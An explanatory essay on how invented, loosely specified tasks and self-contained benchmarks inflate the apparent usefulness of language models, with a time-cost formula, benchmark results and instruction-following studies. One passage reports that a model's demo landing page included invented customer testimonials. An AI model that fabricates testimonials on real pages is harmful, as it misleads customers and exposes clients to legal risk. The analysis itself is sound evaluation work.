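# How Tests on Invented, Loosely Specified Tasks Inflate the Apparent Usefulness of Language Models

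## What a task asks for and what makes a result usable

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then train it to follow instructions, so that it can write an essay, a contract or a working computer program on request. People judge these models mostly by giving them tasks. Some tasks come from real jobs, but for many, someone invents a product, a company or a patient, asks the model to do something with it, and judges the result. A model often looks far more useful on invented tasks than it proves to be in a real job, and much of the difference comes from what each task requires of a result.

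The same job can have an easy version and a hard one. In the easy version, someone types "make a landing page for a smart water bottle". A landing page is the web page people reach when they click on an advertisement. The bottle doesn't exist, so the model can make up its name, its price, its colour, what its sensor does and even some satisfied customers. Almost any page that loads and looks good will do.

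In the hard version, the nine-word request comes from a company that sells a bottle, and it includes none of the details the page depends on. Apple, for instance, sells the HidrateSpark PRO, which has a glowing sensor that records how much its owner drinks and sends the figure over Bluetooth to an app. The app can read personal details and step counts from the health records on the owner's phone. A page for that bottle has to describe the plastic, the two lids and the compatible devices correctly. Suppose the company also has its own typefaces and a list of words it never uses, and the software its staff use to edit the website accepts only certain kinds of page block. Its lawyer wants a privacy notice, because the app handles health data, and will not let the page promise a medical benefit. Its head of marketing, who must approve the page, turned down the last one for being too jokey.

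The *brief* is the instructions and materials that the worker, human or model, receives. A *requirement* is anything the result must satisfy to be accepted, whether or not it appears in the brief. If the brief asks for a blue button, the blue button is a requirement. *Real-world constraints* are requirements that come from facts outside the brief, such as the company's content system, its legal duties and its head of marketing, and they would hold even if nobody had written a brief. The *grader* is the person or program that decides whether a result passes. The grader for the invented bottle is usually whoever typed the request. The real bottle has several graders, including the content system, which rejects any page it cannot load.

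The same page can also appear in different kinds of trial. If someone posts it online with the nine-word request above it, it is a *demonstration*, a published example that the publisher has usually picked. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's newest model for "the most impressive thing I can share with people", and it made a video with a twist ending without further feedback. He put the result at about the level of a human expert. The video is evidence of what the model can do, but it is hard to see how it could have failed such a loose request except by being dull. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, such as fifty invented products and a panel that picks the better of two pages for each. In a *pilot*, people use the model in their own work or for their own needs. The bottle company's web team might build its next ten pages with the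 model while somebody records the hours spent and how many pages the head of marketing sends back.

In pilots and many benchmarks, the model works as an *agent*. It takes a step, such as opening a file or running a program, reads the output, and chooses the next step, until it stops and hands over a result. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools and files and lets it take repeated steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together, so a bad score may be due to the scaffold.

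### Two ways a test can be easier than the job

A *loosely specified* task has a brief with few requirements and no client to add others, so many different results count as success. The invented bottle is an example. The problem is easy to miss because models often fill the gaps well. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected sixty plausible requirements for three jobs, including writing product descriptions for an online shop, and left half of the requirements out of each set of instructions. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements (70.7%) and worst on conditional ones (22.9%), which apply only in certain circumstances, such as a visa reminder for a trip abroad.

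The models in that experiment are long out of date, and the stronger ones guessed better, so current models presumably guess better still. But a model that has learned from a million landing pages what they usually contain still won't know that this head of marketing dislikes jokes. If that isn't written down anywhere the model can look, even a more capable model can only find out by asking.

A *self-contained* task is easier than the job for a different reason: its brief supplies all the information needed. Suppose a conscientious tester sits down with the bottle company and writes out the typefaces, the forbidden words, the permitted page blocks, the privacy text and the matter of the jokes. The brief now runs to four pages. A model can certainly fail this task, and a pass means something. But the tester has spent two days asking people questions, and those two days were part of the job.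 (Strictly speaking, the nine-word request is self-contained as well, since an invented bottle has no facts to find.)

Test designers have a good reason for giving the model everything it needs. Anthropic advises that the task description should make clear whatever the grader checks. Its example is a programming benchmark in which some tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the automatic grader looked in one particular place. An agent could write a perfect script and fail, so the score would be a poor measure of its ability. Anthropic also advises that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on any result of a good task. Two heads of marketing would not reliably agree about the same piece of work. The practices that make a benchmark fair therefore also remove the work of finding out what someone wants.

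In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built a benchmark from tasks that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. They list as a limitation that each prompt contains the full context. When they shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure or how to format the final document, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI. In all three, the model gets a single written prompt, works alone and hands in one set of results, with no company policies to follow and nobody to ask.

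Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured the effect of missing information. They took tasks that models could already do from a full brief and deleted one or two pieces of information about the goal (who a summary is for), the limits (whether "top customers" means by revenue or by number), the inputs (where the latest data is stored) or the context (which team to send something to). On a set of tasks that involve operating other software, Claude Opus 4.5 passed every task when given the full brief and three attempts. It passed 60.5% with one piece missing and 38.7% with two missing. When it could ask questions of a simulated user who knew the answers, those rates rose to 73.7% and 80.6%.

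Half of the shortened tasks in the sample were included because agents had failed them in every trial run, so the drop shows how much a missing fact hurts performance when the fact matters, but not how often it matters. The simulated user is also much more helpful than people in most offices, because it replies at once and always knows the missing fact. Even so, the recovery shows that much of the agents' apparent inability was a lack of information that they could get by asking.

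A loosely specified task gives the worker almost no information and a well-made self-contained task gives all the information needed, but neither leaves the worker anything to find out. This affects what people can infer from a good score.

### Capability, usefulness and the time a job takes

*Capability* is what a model can produce under favourable conditions. *Usefulness* is what a user gains after paying for briefing, checking and repair. Measured in hours, the person's expected time on a job done with AI is

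expected time = briefing + checking + (1 − p) × repair

where p is the chance that the grader accepts the model's result. Briefing and checking cost their full amount every time. Repair costs something only when the result fails, which happens with probability 1 − p.

Take a job that needs 10 hours by hand, and vary the other quantities.

| Briefing | Checking | Repair if rejected | Chance of acceptance (p) | Expected time |
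|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 8 hours | 0.9 | 2.8 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 8 hours | 0.3 | 7.6 hours |
| 2 hours | 3 hours | 9 hours | 0.9 | 5.9 hours |
| 2 hours | 3 hours | 9 hours | 0.3 | 11.3 hours |

In the last row, the user would have done better to work without the model. Briefing and checking take five hours whether or not the model succeeds, so it has to succeed more than four times in nine to save any time, and even a model that never failed could only halve the job. With the shorter briefing and checking, a model that always failed would add no time, since 1 + 1 + 8 comes to the original ten hours. The user can't tell from a benchmark score which of these situations applies.

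Both kinds of easy test make the formula overstate the time saved, and readers of the result cannot tell by how much. A loosely specified task pushes p towards 1, because hardly any result can fail, and checking takes almost no time, because there is nothing to check against. A self-contained task gives an accurate p for its particular brief but leaves out briefing time, because someone else wrote the brief before timing began.

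The formula is similar to one in GDPval, which shows how much review and rework can reduce a model's apparent speedup. On the tasks Patwardhan and colleagues analysed, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster than the professional, but graders preferred its work only 39% of the time. If the professional reviews every attempt and redoes the failures from scratch, the whole process is only 1.12 times faster than working unaided. For the older GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.87, which means the process is slower than working unaided.

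Assuming a full redo is harsh, because a failed draft is often worth something. Patwardhan and colleagues say their calculation probably penalises the model too much. The independent researcher Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, therefore assumed that repair takes no time and got a speedup of 3.56 times. GPT-5's true speedup is somewhere between 1.12 and 3.56 times, far below 90. Neither bound includes time for briefing.

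A score usually does not give p directly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own organisation's work. The two best models met 65% of the points on which the organisation would judge an employee, yet every result would have been sent back for revision or discarded. A score of 65% is therefore compatible with a p of zero, though it may well mean a shorter repair, which is a different term in the formula. A few weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again showed a gap between capability and usefulness. None of the six models tested, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index of capability, met the standard for an employee.

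Briefing and checking also explain why help with a small job can be worse than none. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), AI assistance sped up six of 24 short tasks, such as writing a longer product review or editing a long text. It slowed down five, including naming the colour that white and black make when mixed, because typing that question takes longer than answering it.

The formula leaves out errors that nobody catches. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page financial brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One compares the draft with the original filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst has saved far more time, but whoever finds the two wrong figures later will have to deal with them. To account for such errors, Lijo divides the minutes saved per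 task by the extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three more errors in every hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

How carefully people check a model's work depends on how good they think the model is. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer rather than on people, giving it drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it mostly did not check, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. People may behave differently, but a web team that estimated the error rate from a test about an invented water bottle would be similarly misinformed.

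## Building a website for an invented product from a short prompt

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton business school, asked Fable 5.2 for a video and also told it to "launch a business to make me money". The only other instructions for the business were that it had to bring in at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month, and that the model was to do everything else.

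Fable screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service for sales representatives who sell equipment to cities. It tells them which park and water projects a city is funding or designing before the city asks for bids. For the first issues, the model read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. It also compiled files on what cities already own, including age and purchase price, and wrote a marketing plan with proposed prices. Then it began setting up scheduled tasks to run the business and asked whether it could start sending public-records requests to local governments. Mollick told it to put together a demonstration instead.

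He evaluates business plans for a living, and he called this one plausible and well thought out. He would have been impressed to get it from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But he said it might well fail, and the model estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. He stopped because he feared the business would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. Fable seemed to assume that the necessary infrastructure would be easy to create, but it did not exist yet, and he did not know how the model would handle sales and marketing. He concluded that AI probably cannot yet run a business consistently on its own, though he suspected that with a few hours of human work a week he could make a real attempt at this one.

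Most of that brief is loose, since almost any lawful business would do. The $20,000 requirement is demanding, though, and only customers could have shown whether the result met it. Mollick's caution on behalf of those customers was sensible, but it ended the test before the hardest requirement could be tested. The limit on his own time had in effect gone too, since three hours a week is thirteen hours a month, about forty times the twenty minutes he had allowed.

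### Examples from model launches

Developers and early testers publish examples of this kind with nearly every new model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Mollick (2026) showed several games in *What it feels like to work with Mythos*, including one made from the prompt "Balatro, but for the game of coin flips" (Balatro is a video game built on poker hands). After the first prompt, he gave only a couple more for each game, such as "make it better". He found the coin game quite fun, and no one had required anything else of it.

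An example closer to commercial web design comes from the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex in February. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2026) compares landing pages made by the new model and its predecessor. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex Wants to be More than a Coding Copilot* (Waters, 2026), the prompt for one of them described a page for "Quiet KPI" in some detail, including its look, components and typography. OpenAI pointed out that the new model, by default, showed the yearly plan as a discounted monthly price and made a rotating display of testimonials with three different user quotes, where the older model included only one. OpenAI thought this made the page feel more "production-ready by default".

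Quiet KPI appears to be an invented product, so the testimonials from its three satisfied users are probably invented too. On a real company's page they would be a legal problem, because a Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited fake testimonials in the United States since October 2024. The testimonials were one of the two features that made the page look more finished, but a client would have had to remove them or replace them with real ones.

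### What a paying client adds

A screenshot shows whether a page is attractive. It shows very little of what else a client needs from a commissioned website.

| Requirement | How a good-looking page can still fail |
|---|---|
| True claims | The quoted customers do not exist, or the company no longer sells at that price |
| Brand assets | The logo is an old version, or the company has no licence for the photograph |
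| Existing content system | Staff cannot change a price without calling a programmer |
| Accessibility law | The text is too pale for people with weak sight, or a screen reader finds no label on the "buy" button |
| Privacy law | A tracking script starts before the visitor has agreed to it |
| Payments | A customer who clicks twice pays twice |
| Approval | The head of sales wanted a different product at the top |
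| Upkeep | A year later a component has a security flaw, and nobody knows whose job it is to update it |

These requirements are common, and each gives the page another way to fail. The European Accessibility Act, for instance, has applied to most online shops in the EU since June 2025. Current models can easily label a button, and they can meet many of the other requirements once someone has gathered the details from the price list, the brand manual, the lawyer and the payment provider's settings.

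Upkeep is the hardest to judge from a demonstration, because it begins only after the demonstration ends. A longer test by Mollick gives some idea of what can go wrong. According to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), Fable 5.2 and a group of agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, of uneven quality and with a good deal of repetition. Mollick told the model to stop building new worlds and polish the ones it had. A few days later he found that, to do the polishing properly, it had set up an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

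### From "this looks finished" to "this would transform the work"

A striking page invites a conclusion about people's jobs. Hardly anyone spells out the reasoning, but it has to go roughly like this:

1. The page does what the prompt asked.
2. Someone who had commissioned the page would have accepted it.
3. The visible part is finished, so the rest is finished too.
4. Other people would get equally good results for their own requests.
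5. So the model can do the job, and it will transform the work of the people who do it now.

Some people who admire a demonstration claim only that the model is capable. Stephen Downes, a Canadian who writes about online learning and could not afford to test Fable at length, called Mollick's post "a convincing demonstration of how capable AI has become". The post supports that claim, but a claim about usefulness needs the other steps as well.

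The page usually does what the prompt asked, but that shows little when the prompt leaves most choices open. Fable could have picked any business, and it picked one that works from public documents, which a model can read in bulk. A designer whose client sells water bottles cannot switch to a product that is easier to write about.

There is some evidence that loose requests are easy to satisfy. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou et al., 2026) uses 369 requests that people had typed into an in-house copy of a public web-building contest. Half were no longer than 105 characters, and 63.4% were not fully specified. The researchers turned each request into a checklist, taking care not to add requirements of their own. Seventeen models then built an application for each request, and a model judge checked the applications against the lists. On average the applications met about 94% of the items, and even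 the weakest model met nearly 90%. Checklist scores therefore barely separate strong models from weak ones, and they are even weaker evidence of whether a client would pay for the result.

No customer ever saw Prebid Brief, so it is unknown whether a client would have accepted the page. In another of Mollick's tests, he was more or less the client himself. He asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, in a form that was fun and engaging. The first version was a fifteen-week course website with tests. It was accurate, but he told the model that it was "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". The next attempt was a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked for explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered, the model wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about the poems.

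The model needed only a few minutes for each fix, but it noticed none of these problems itself. A person had to judge each version and point out what was wrong. Mollick wonders whether he was partly at fault for not specifying what he wanted, but that makes little difference to an estimate of how much work is left for people.

A polished website is weaker evidence of finished work when a model built it than when a human designer did. People naturally take polish as a sign that the rest is done, because with human work it usually is. A designer has normally settled the text, prices and structure before aligning every margin and animating every button, since the client might still reject the page and the effort would be wasted. A model can add polish with very little effort, before any of those things are settled.

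Liu and colleagues scored looks and usability separately. Judges rated looks from screenshots, and usability from the record of an agent that clicked through the application. Models with higher average scores for looks tended to have higher average scores for usability, with a correlation of 0.85. Between individual applications the correlation was only 0.36, so differences in looks account for about 13% of the variation in usability. GPT-5.6 Sol came first for looks and sixth for usability. Polish is some evidence that a page works, but much weaker evidence than people who commission websites are used to.

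Human judges can miss the difference too. In one pair of Sudoku games, the voter preferred the better-looking one, although it crashed once the player entered the game and the plainer one worked. Among the 50 pairs in which the benchmark had a clear favourite, this was the only one where the voter disagreed with the benchmark, so it doesn't show that voters generally ignore crashes. Waters worries that because the output is polished enough to pass a casual review, busy teams may publish designs they did not choose.

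Finally, the examples people see are selected. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote to its September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the clips shown are "edited excerpts". Even without editing, selection can make a model look much more reliable than it is. If a model makes a striking page one time in five, a person who makes ten pages and posts the best will have a striking one to show about 89% of the time.

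The tasks are also selected. The blog kuber.studio lists the five tests that filled its author's feed within an hour of Astra's release, among them recreating Minecraft from one prompt and drawing a pelican on a bicycle. These tests never change, so a company can prepare for them before its next launch. It is reasonable to suspect that companies do this, but it is unproven.

Selecting which results to show does not always make a model look better, and it does not explain every striking result. In June Mollick showed games partly because many of the most impressive results would interest only a small part of his readership. The day after Mollick's November post, Turner (2026), in *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, reused the prompt for "the most impressive thing", putting in the name of his own blog. From that single prompt he got, in about fifteen minutes, a working web application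 that writes a sentence as DNA, "sequences" it into short fragments with errors and reassembles them. This used about 5% of his weekly allowance on a $20-a-month plan. So a second person got a striking result on the first try, but he too had asked for nothing in particular, and a company that wants its own bottle described correctly could not infer much from his result.

### Votes and workflow tests

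Public contests reduce the problem of selection because the person judging a page did not pick it from a set of outputs. In the best known, now called Code Arena, a user types a request such as "Build a simple chess game", two models build it, and the user tries both and votes. Voters weigh function, usability and fidelity to the request as well as "design, taste, and aesthetics", according to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*. By 19 June 2026, Arena (2026) had counted 391,241 votes on 90 models.

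The votes become ratings through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each model has a fixed strength and finds the strengths that best fit the wins and losses. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. In June, Claude Fable 5 had 1654 and GLM-5.2 had 1593, so voters should prefer Fable's page about 59% of the time.

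These ratings show which page people prefer, not whether it meets a fixed standard, so a model could lead the table with pages that no company would publish. Voters can mark both pages as bad, and in an early analysis of the contest, Arena found that 18% of votes did so. A large share of the votes in that analysis came from the sample prompts on the main screen. Removing duplicates cut the total from 103,096 votes to 61,473 but hardly changed the ranking. The contest's standing instructions at the time told models to use a grey box with a dashed border wherever a placeholder picture was needed. That rule is sensible for a contest, but it leaves brand assets out of the test entirely.

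The votes reflect more than looks. Liu and colleagues' automatic ranking, which gives two thirds of its weight to usability and meeting the request, has a rank correlation of 0.89 with Code Arena's across the 17 models. But both rankings are based on loose requests that don't come from clients, so their agreement doesn't show how well either would match results on commissioned work.

A stricter test is to use the application as a customer would. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 descriptions of web applications, from habit trackers to a tool for approving purchases. The descriptions are longer than the short prompts people type into app-building tools but much shorter than a full product document, according to Vals AI, the company behind the benchmark. A model gets up to five hours to build each application. Then an agent opens it in a browser and works through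 a set of workflows. For a social network, one workflow is to create an account, write a post, comment on it and sign out.

In the original results, from March 2026, the best model was GPT-5.3-Codex, whose landing page had seemed production-ready. It passed 61.8% of the workflows overall, 71.3% on the 37 applications that needed no outside service, and 29.6% on the seven that needed both email and card payments. Seven applications is a small sample, but the average over all 16 models also fell, from 34.2% to 13.5%. In applications that started, 46.7% of the failures were missing features, and another 20.4% were problems with signing up, logging in or getting the right kind of account.

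Scores have risen quickly since. In Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), updated on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 83.5%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.9%. These scores understate the improvement because the pass mark has gone up. Until November a workflow passed if 90% of its steps worked, but now every step has to work. Workflows average about ten steps, so under the old rule a shop could pass a ten-step test with a broken "pay" button.

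Vals AI applied the new grading to applications that models had already built. Fable 5 scored 90.35% in June, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), and now scores 75.30%. The same revision added a second model that discards failures caused by the testing agent. That change should have raised scores, so the stricter pass mark probably lowered Fable 5's score by more than fifteen points.

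Programs that grade web pages also need checking. When Tran and colleagues had people repeat the tests by hand on 18 applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with them on 86.4% of the steps and GPT-5.2 on 36.1%. *WebDevJudge* (Li et al., 2026) also found a significant gap between model judges and human experts. Tran and colleagues' benchmark relies on judgements like those of the Claude models rather than GPT-5.2's, and the judge alone is unlikely to explain the large differences between applications with and without payments.

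At 83.5%, about one workflow in six still fails, even though the tasks are self-contained and every tested feature is either in the description or clearly follows from it. Tran and colleagues did not measure visual design, security or how easy the code is to maintain. The payment service runs in test mode, and no client has to approve anything.

### What a demonstration does prove

A single demonstration is enough to refute the claim that a model cannot do something. How much more it proves depends on what could have gone wrong. Mollick also gave Fable a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys and asked for a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the key colours and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six games that worked on the first try. The keyboard was a real-world constraint,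 since wrong code would have left the keys dark, so this is better evidence than the Prebid Brief website, even though the website looks more like a job.

Prototypes are also useful in themselves. OpenAI describes the pages that GPT-5.3-Codex makes from loose prompts as "a stronger starting canvas", which is a much more modest claim than "production-ready". A client who cannot say what a page should look like can usually say what is wrong with the one on the screen, so a rough version made in an hour can reveal requirements that nobody had written down. At the December prices on Vibe Code Bench, GPT-6.2 Sol builds an application in about 48 minutes for $3.23 on average, so a web team can afford to make several and discard them before a meeting.

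Mollick thinks the Auden site would have taken people months, given its mix of scholarship, design and literary analysis, and it is hard to imagine anyone paying for that. Without Fable there would have been no site, so it makes no sense to calculate how many hours it saved. Much the same is true of the coin-flipping game and the DNA application.

Small personal tools may be the clearest case in which a demonstration from a one-line prompt is a fair preview of what the user will get. Tran and colleagues class 24 of their 100 applications as things a person would build for their own use, mostly without a log-in. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 76.9% of the workflows for the personal tools in the test set, compared with 49.4% for internal company tools. Someone who wants a habit tracker for themselves is its only user and judge, and will probably be content with any sensible design.

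## Why each added requirement lowers the success rate

Unlike a personal habit tracker, a company's purchasing tool has to follow the company's spending limits, work with its staff accounts and send records to the finance department in the right form. Elementary probability explains much of the gap between the two. Call A the set of results that the grader would accept, and P(x) the probability that the model produces the result x from a given brief. Then

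chance of success = the sum of P(x) over all x in A

A new requirement rules out every result that breaks it and can't make any other result acceptable. If the brief doesn't change, the chance of success can therefore only fall or stay the same. For the nine-word request about an invented water bottle, nearly every page the model is likely to make is acceptable. For the company that sells a real bottle, any page with the wrong lids, a forbidden word or a joke is unacceptable, which leaves only a small part of what the model is likely to make.

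Once a task has a requirement, stating it in the brief usually raises the success rate, because it shifts P toward acceptable results and leaves A unchanged. A good brief can recover much of the success rate lost to the requirements, but only if its writer knows what they are.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a model meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of requirements, which is 54% for 12 requirements and 21% for 30. If the model meets each one 99% of the time, the figures are 89% and 74%. An improvement of four percentage points on each requirement therefore more than triples the success rate on the task with 30 requirements.

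Twelve is a realistic number. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from the instructions of real agent applications, has about 11.9 constraints per instruction.

The assumption that misses are unrelated is less realistic. A model that misunderstands a job will probably break several requirements, and a page that the content system can't load fails every check that needs a loaded page. Suppose the model meets each requirement 99% of the time on the easiest four-fifths of jobs and 79% of the time on the rest. The average is still 95%, but the success rate falls much less steeply as requirements are added, because the misses are concentrated on the hard jobs and more of the other jobs meet every requirement.

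| How often the model meets each requirement | All of 12 | All of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, misses unrelated | 54% | 21% |
| 95% on average, misses concentrated in one job in five | 72% | 59% |
| 99%, misses unrelated | 89% | 74% |

If a model meets each of 12 requirements 95% of the time, it meets all 12 on between 40% and 95% of jobs. The rate is 40% if no job has more than one miss and 95% if the misses always fall on the same jobs. Requirements that conflict, such as a full explanation in very few words, push the rate towards 40%.

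Requirements also differ in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists how often OpenAI's GPT-4o followed each of 15 rules when given that rule alone. It always included a title or avoided commas when told to, but it wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time and followed the hardest rule, about counting characters, 62% of the time. A single requirement that hard lowers the success rate for the whole task, even if the others are easy.

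The bottom row of the table also shows the effect of a checking pass. If someone checks a finished page against the full list of requirements and fixes 80% of the misses, the miss rate falls from 5% to 1%. On a job with 12 requirements, the chance of acceptance then rises from 54% to 89%, although the hours spent checking count against the time the model saves. This calculation assumes that fixing one thing doesn't break another.

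### Guessable and unguessable requirements

Most small businesses want a contact form on their website, so a model that has learned from many such sites will include one unasked. Refund terms are harder to guess. Suppose 40% of comparable firms give customers 30 days to return a product and no other period is as common. The best guess is then 30 days, and it is right 40% of the time. A more capable model can't guess better, because the answer depends on what this particular firm decided.

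Suppose a job has ten typical requirements and two that depend on facts such as the refund period. If a better model meets each typical requirement 99% of the time instead of 95%, its chance of meeting all 12 rises from about 10% to 14%. If it also looks up the two facts and gets each right 95% of the time, that chance rises to 82%. For an invented product those facts don't exist, so any refund period counts as correct and the test measures only the typical requirements.

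Yang and colleagues set 20 requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They tested o3-mini, Llama 3.3 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, none newer than January 2025. The models reliably met 41.1% of the requirements left out of their instructions. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 in the worst case.

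Models also guessed unstated requirements inconsistently. How often a model met one depended on what else was in the instructions, and varied more than twice as much as for a stated requirement. Yang and colleagues then compared three successive versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates changed little or helped, but after an update, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August one, the model became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim when the instructions didn't ask for it.

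Looking things up solves only part of the problem, because a model may find a rule and then not follow it. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave agents the same rule in the same working environment, either in the user's instructions or in a document the agent could find. The open model gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 12.9% of tasks when the user stated it and in 64.9% when it was in the document. Six of the 12 models had gaps of 45 to 64 percentage points. The other six rarely broke rules, and their gaps were only 0.5 to 5.2 points, so a good model can follow a company's documents almost as reliably as its user's instructions. When no document contains a fact the model needs, it has to ask, and agents that could question a simulated user recovered much of their lost success.

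### Why it doesn't work to state everything

Writing down every requirement makes a task clearer, but models meet each one less often when the list is long. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, models met them 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same instructions, GPT-4o's average fell to 85.0% and Llama 3.3's to 79.7%. If misses were independent, a model would meet all 19 requirements in 78% of cases at a rate of 98.7% per requirement, but in only 5% of cases at 85.0%.

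Some requirements conflicted. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made models less likely to describe how the code handles errors. Yang and colleagues found clear conflicts in 11.4% of pairs of requirements. But models also did worse on requirements with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by more than 80%.

One way to limit this drop is to state only the requirements the model doesn't already meet by default. A program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state made the instructions 41% to 45% shorter and raised accuracy by 3.8%. These gains may not carry over to the next version of the model, which may meet different requirements by default, so someone still has to keep the full list and test against it.

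Listing a task's requirements is also hard, because a few good outputs reveal little about the rare ones. If a requirement applies to 20% of cases and the model breaks it in half of those, one output in ten shows the problem. A developer who notices every violation would need to check 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. People who judge a model from one or two demonstrations will usually miss the problem.

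### Following many instructions at once

Newer models follow instructions better than GPT-4o, and several experiments in 2026 tested how much better. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were in every prompt, including a word limit and an exact closing sentence, and the rest named words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. With 80 rules, none of the other four models followed them all in more than 2% of essays.

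The success rate fell more steeply than multiplication alone would predict. A success rate of 94% on ten unrelated rules means the model follows each one about 99.4% of the time, so it should satisfy 40 rules in 77% of essays. It did so in 24%, even though the added rules were simpler than the original five. The longer list therefore seems to have made the model worse at each rule as well as giving it more chances to fail. However, hardly any client bans or demands 75 particular words, so we can learn little about ordinary jobs from the point at which the models broke down.

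In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) used fewer and harder rules, such as writing about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs without the letter "e". GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, fell below a 50% success rate at seven rules. Claude 4.7 Opus did so at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. As the number of rules grew, compliance fell most for rules that a model must keep track of throughout the text, such as a word count, while including a particular word remained easy.

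Vasileva found that whether a model broke one rule was nearly unrelated to whether it broke another. The exceptions mostly involved rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule about sentences. Averaged over all models, each of eight rules was followed about 41% of the time, and all eight were followed together 5.7% of the time. If the rules were unrelated and each was followed 41% of the time, all eight would be followed together less than 0.1% of the time. Most of that difference probably comes from averaging strong models with weak ones, much as the table above averages easy jobs with hard ones.

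*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer departure from independence. Its tasks are conversations in which the user adds up to three formatting rules, and it included only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts. On average, 14 models passed 33.5% of tasks with one rule, 21.7% with two and 13.7% with three. If failures on each rule were independent, the rates for two and three rules would have been roughly 11% and 4%. Every model did better than its own single-rule rate predicted.

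Vasileva also asked models to check and revise their own answers. This raised the share of fully correct answers by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus. Taking the best of five attempts helped only about two fifths as much as it would have if the attempts had failed independently, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. A checker that repairs 80% of misses therefore probably can't be the same model rereading its own work. A few lines of code can check a word count, and current agents can write and run them, but Vasileva gave the models no such tools.

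But a program that checks rules can be too lenient. One of Vasileva's rules asked for code blocks, and in 82.4% of the answers that passed it the blocks were empty. Model judges may be more lenient still. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of the earlier experiments, reports that in the one with GPT-4o's 15 rules, a model judge passed 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while programs passed 21.3%.

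The most encouraging results come from a test closer to office work. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing documents from an outline, with rules attached to particular sections. One section on ice hockey had to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on average, and adding rules elsewhere in the document hardly affected how well it or the other leading models handled a given section. The score of the much smaller GPT-5 nano fell from 0.71 to 0.47 on short documents as the number of rules increased.

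When the rules applied to the whole text, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71, the same as GPT-5 nano, and no model scored above 0.85, even though these tasks had far fewer rules. Requirements that apply to a whole web page, such as house style and forbidden words, may therefore be harder for current models than a price or product specification, which belongs to one part of the page.

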